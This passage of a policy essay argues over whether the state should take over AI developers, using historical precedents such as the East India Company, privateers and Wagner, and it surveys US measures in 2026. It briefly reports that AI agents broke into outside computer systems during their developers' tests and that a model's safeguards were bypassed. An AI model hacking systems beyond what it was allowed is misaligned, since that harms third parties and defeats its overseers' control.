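Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be allowed to keep. The case for a state takeover therefore combines the claims that governments will act, that they should, and that state ownership is the right means. Each claim needs separate evidence.

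### Will governments act?

All six chartered companies covered earlier eventually lost their powers of government, and no major navy now faces licensed privateers. These precedents support the general forecast that states end independent private force, but they are a poor guide to when. Governments usually waited for a bankruptcy, a mutiny or a diplomatic crisis, and none stepped in simply because a private force had become too strong.

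Aschenbrenner's forecast fits the precedents better than it first appears, because he also expects a scare before the state takes over, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or the discovery that China has infiltrated the AI developers.

A defender of the forecast can also argue that strength mattered little in the old cases because none of the forces could have overpowered its home government. The East India Company's 250,000 soldiers were months away from London by ship. Wagner was the only force that marched towards its own capital, and within weeks the Russian army had taken its heavy weapons. This argument is fair, and it makes Britain's long toleration of the Company weak evidence about how Washington would treat AI that could overpower it. But it also leaves Wagner as the only case that supports the forecast.

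Military importance alone has not usually led to a takeover. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, and governments mostly buy these from private firms. They keep secret only the last stages of making ordinary materials into a bomber or a submarine. Whether AI will follow this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. If the military has to add its own data, equipment and training, it can buy the model openly and guard the rest.

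The comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger if the model is dangerous as delivered. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control when it restricted Mythos to selected partners. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic judged that it could make software weaknesses too easy to find for general release. A company that considers its own product too dangerous for general sale gives the government a reason to want a say in who gets it, but that is far from showing that the government will want to run the company.

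### Should they?

The best historical argument for a takeover is that governments found it hard to regulate private forces with their own income. The East India Company's shareholders kept Warren Hastings in office against the wishes of the House of Commons, and the Company kept conquering territory after Parliament condemned conquest in 1784. Wagner has kept its gold mine in the Central African Republic although Moscow wants its own troops there. Wagner also turned on the government that had paid and armed it. A developer with decisive AI might also turn on its government, which might not get a second chance to stop it.

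A revolt by an AI company would also need fewer people. Many of the men Leander Starr Jameson gathered to invade the Transvaal asked whose orders they would be under and refused to go. Aschenbrenner suggests that the head of an AI company could overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would by then do most of their work.

The same problem arises if the government controls the AI. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that make a state safer than a company. A president who could rely on AI systems would need fewer generals, so a state takeover could weaken one of the safeguards meant to justify it.

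Wagner's mutiny is also ambiguous evidence. Prigozhin marched because the defence ministry was about to take his men from him. The case supports taking command before a private force is strong enough to resist, but it shows that a badly handled takeover can cause the revolt it was meant to prevent.

Transferring military power to the state did not guarantee restraint. Britain took command of the British South Africa Company's police in 1896, after they had attacked the Transvaal. Three years later, Britain was at war with the Transvaal, with a far larger army than the company's force. The governments that banned privateers in 1856 left their own navies free to capture merchant ships.

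Transferring military power from a company to the state changes who answers for the use of force. After 1858, British ministers had to tell Parliament when they ordered hostilities in India, and they could no longer blame a company. This helped members of Parliament, but it helped Indians much less because they could not vote in parliamentary elections. The benefit of a takeover therefore depends on who can hold the government to account.

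Aschenbrenner sees this problem. He notes that most of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials who run its AI successor. But he also writes that the government is needed "regardless of the Administration", so his plan relies heavily on the Senate to check whichever administration is in power.

Opponents of government control start from this distrust. Adam Thierer observes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control or public ownership. That is a reason to examine such calls carefully, but governments did take sole possession of nuclear weapons, and few people think they should have allowed a private market in them.

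David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, fears more specifically that Democrats will create a department that approves new models and then uses its power to suppress opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks was predicting what his political opponents would do, and the site shares his politics. Still, the worry applies to either party. In August a federal judge found that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

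### Is ownership the right means?

The best argument against public ownership is that states have often controlled private force without it. Britain gained the final say over the East India Company's policy in 1784 and took command of the British South Africa Company's police in 1896, but both companies kept paying for their forces. American privateers remained privately owned throughout the War of 1812. The United States kept hiring private armed guards after the Nisour Square killings.

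A government that wants control of an AI developer has at least four options:

- **Full ownership:** the government buys or seizes the company.
- **Soft nationalization:** the government leaves the shareholders in place and gradually gains control over the company's decisions.
- **Licensing:** the company needs official permission to train or release a powerful model.
- **Contract control:** the government sets conditions as a customer.

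The Cairo Review predicts soft nationalization in the United States, in stages. The government would first require reports and tests to learn what developers are building. It would then demand a say over who may use the riskiest models. Next, it would bring developers into classified work and give them priority for chips and electricity. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Soft nationalization becomes a state takeover only if the government gains operating control.

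The table sets out what each option would probably have changed in the historical cases. These are judgements about events that did not happen.

| | East India Company | British South Africa Company | Blackwater | Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full ownership** | Ministers answer for the wars, but London is still five months away | Crown officers command the police, so a raid is much less likely | The government has to find more soldiers or employ its own guards | Prigozhin has no army, and Russia cannot deny involvement |
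| **Soft nationalization** | Much like the system after 1784, which did not stop the wars | Much like the system after 1896, which ended the company's power to start a war | Officials approve and supervise operations | The ministry takes command early; its late attempt in 2023 provoked a mutiny |
| **Licensing** | Parliament has leverage each time the charter comes up for renewal | The charter already allowed controls, but ministers did not use them | Bad firms may lose their licences, usually after the harm | Russia first has to make such companies legal |
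| **Contract control** | Little effect, because taxes paid for the army | Little effect, because the company paid for its own police | Strong, because the company depended on government work | Strong in Ukraine, weak where Wagner had gold |

Full state ownership would have helped most with Jameson and Prigozhin, because both men personally commanded the force they misused. It would have done less to prevent the East India Company's wars, which owed much to India's distance from London.

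Licensing worked best with privateers, because a prize court checked every capture before anyone could sell it. A licence to release an AI model would work similarly, since a developer earns most of its money by selling access. But it would not cover what a developer does with a model before release. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during their developers' tests, and a rule about releases would not have prevented that.

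Contracts are a state's weakest means of controlling a company that has many other customers. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models.

A government that takes over a developer can seize its computers and models but cannot make its staff do good work, a drawback the table omits. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state could take over a developer more easily than Washington could. If the best researchers left or the work slowed, the company might fall behind its rivals even with privileged access to the state's computers. Britain had less trouble in 1858 because the Company's officials were willing to serve the Queen. An American takeover would also raise questions about compensation, patents and constitutional rights that the courts could take years to settle.

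Aschenbrenner's contractor model avoids some of these problems, which may be why he prefers it. The historical cases support it better than they support nationalization, provided that officials use the powers they have.

### Adam Smith and the public stake

Some politicians want the government to own part of an AI company. Critics of this idea use an argument that Adam Smith made against the East India Company in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith thought the Company governed badly because it considered its role as ruler "an appendix to that of the merchant".

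*America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026), from the free-market think tank CEI, applies this to a current policy and a proposal. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in firms such as the chipmaker Intel, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of each leading AI company. CEI argues that a government with shares in one company can no longer regulate that company's competitors fairly. Officials might favour the government's investment when they award contracts or export licences, and managers would focus more on politicians than on customers.

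CEI's best example is the 1773 rescue of the East India Company. Parliament wanted the Company to repay its loan, so it let the Company sell its surplus tea in America without paying duty in Britain. This undercut American merchants and led to the Boston Tea Party.

The Company's earlier payments to the government for Bengal's revenue also fit the argument. Parliament reformed the Company only when it ran out of money, not during the famine of 1770. The payments gave ministers a reason not to ask what was happening in Bengal, though they may just have been slow to learn of it.

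Defenders of public stakes reply that the Company's shares belonged to private investors, so it was not an example of a public stake. They add that its abuses came from a monopoly, an army and the power to tax, and that buying shares in an AI company would not give that company any of these. CEI concedes that today's companies have no territory to govern and that competition with China is a real security concern. These points weaken the analogy considerably, but they don't answer the complaint about a regulator with money at stake.

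Another reply is that the government's stakes can be passive, as with Intel, where it has no authority over the board. The Competitive Enterprise Institute answers that managers will want to please a shareholder who also regulates them, whatever the agreement says.

An episode at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, partly supports CEI. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after his removal, reportedly under intense White House lobbying (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. But the government had no stake in Nvidia at the time. If it can influence the choice of a chief executive without owning shares, barring it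 from owning them will not protect companies from political pressure.

The design of the stake may matter more than its size. Kim describes two proposals in *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard*. Under one, the public would hold non-voting shares that pay dividends. Under the other, the government would hold a "golden share", which would bring in little money but let it veto decisions that threaten public safety. Either would avoid some of the conflict that CEI describes, because neither combines substantial income with control, as a large voting stake like the one Sanders proposes would.

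Kim's historical model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that Congress set up after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River. The authority is a useful precedent for public computing or electricity, but it never had to take command of weapons.

Smith objected to mixtures of company and state, so his objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's joint venture than to full nationalization, which would leave no private shareholders for the government to favour. Opponents of full nationalization would need other arguments, such as the loss of competition and staff.

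### What the US government had done by December 2026

The US government has moved towards both commanding and owning companies, mostly by improvising. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026).

President Trump has also considered taking government stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent of the company, according to Mint. In November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. None of these ideas appears to have become a deal.

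Developers' cooperation with the government on new models is mostly voluntary. An executive order in June invited developers to give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and rejected any system of licences. But the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access, which would make the arrangement less voluntary than the order suggests.

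In the same month, the government came the closest it has so far to commanding an AI developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version. Officials believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The restriction was temporary, but it showed that the government could take a model off the market without owning any part of its developer.

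On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
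4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe how to test a model. A privateer's owners, by contrast, could not choose the judge who ruled on their captures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the accord as "police yourselves". The accord may still be useful, because an outside auditor could find problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. An executive order signed the same day was mostly about vocabulary. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

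Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to hold the first board reviews by the same date.

Stronger measures may follow. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to send Trump recommendations. It is to consider whether the law should require developers to report hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

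Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. A House bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to suspend or shut down an AI product. Democrats won the November elections and plan more AI bills when they take control of Congress in January, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Most of these proposals are forms of licensing or emergency command, but a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes the draft as contingency planning, which seems right, since it does not propose an immediate takeover.

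### How much time would a government have?

Britain took eighty-five years to get from the Regulating Act, its first serious regulation of the East India Company, to absorbing the company's army. Aschenbrenner's timetable, which has superintelligence arriving by 2030, would leave far less time. His dates may well be wrong, but even much slower progress could be too fast for a government that learns from its mistakes as slowly as Parliament, which took eleven years to correct the Act's weaknesses.

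Much of Britain's delay was a choice, because ministers found the arrangement convenient. Governments can move faster when they want to. For example, Joseph Chamberlain took command of the South Africa Company's police about three months after the Jameson Raid. More recently, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes' warning of its order, according to the company.

But a government can stop an activity much faster than it can learn to run it. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the United States did not begin a full-scale effort to build one until December 1941. Britain could take over India's government fifteen months after the mutiny began because British officials had supervised the Company for seventy-four years and the Company's own staff stayed on.

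If AI advances quickly, the government would need inspectors, technical staff and clear legal powers before a crisis. It could put these in place without buying a developer, and they would be useful whether it later chose licensing or a takeover. Otherwise it would have to rely on emergency orders, which can be fast but may be based on evidence that nobody outside the government can check. Anthropic says the June order came with no specifics about the danger.
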